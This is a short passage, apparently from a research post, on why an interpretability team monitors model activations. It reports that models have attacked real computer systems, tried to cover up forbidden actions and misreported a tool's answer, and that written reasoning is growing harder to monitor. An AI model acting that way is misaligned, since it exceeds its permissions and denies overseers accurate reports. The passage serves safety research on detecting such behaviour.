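Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on reading activations. The first is that developers have relied heavily on models' written reasoning to catch problems, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know what led the model to act, and they can't wait for a complete theory of the network.

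The team now focuses on monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Fully decomposing a model is no longer the main goal, but partial decompositions can still help with these tasks. For example, when Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer, written explanations suggested the cause, and an attribution graph built from sparse latents supported it.
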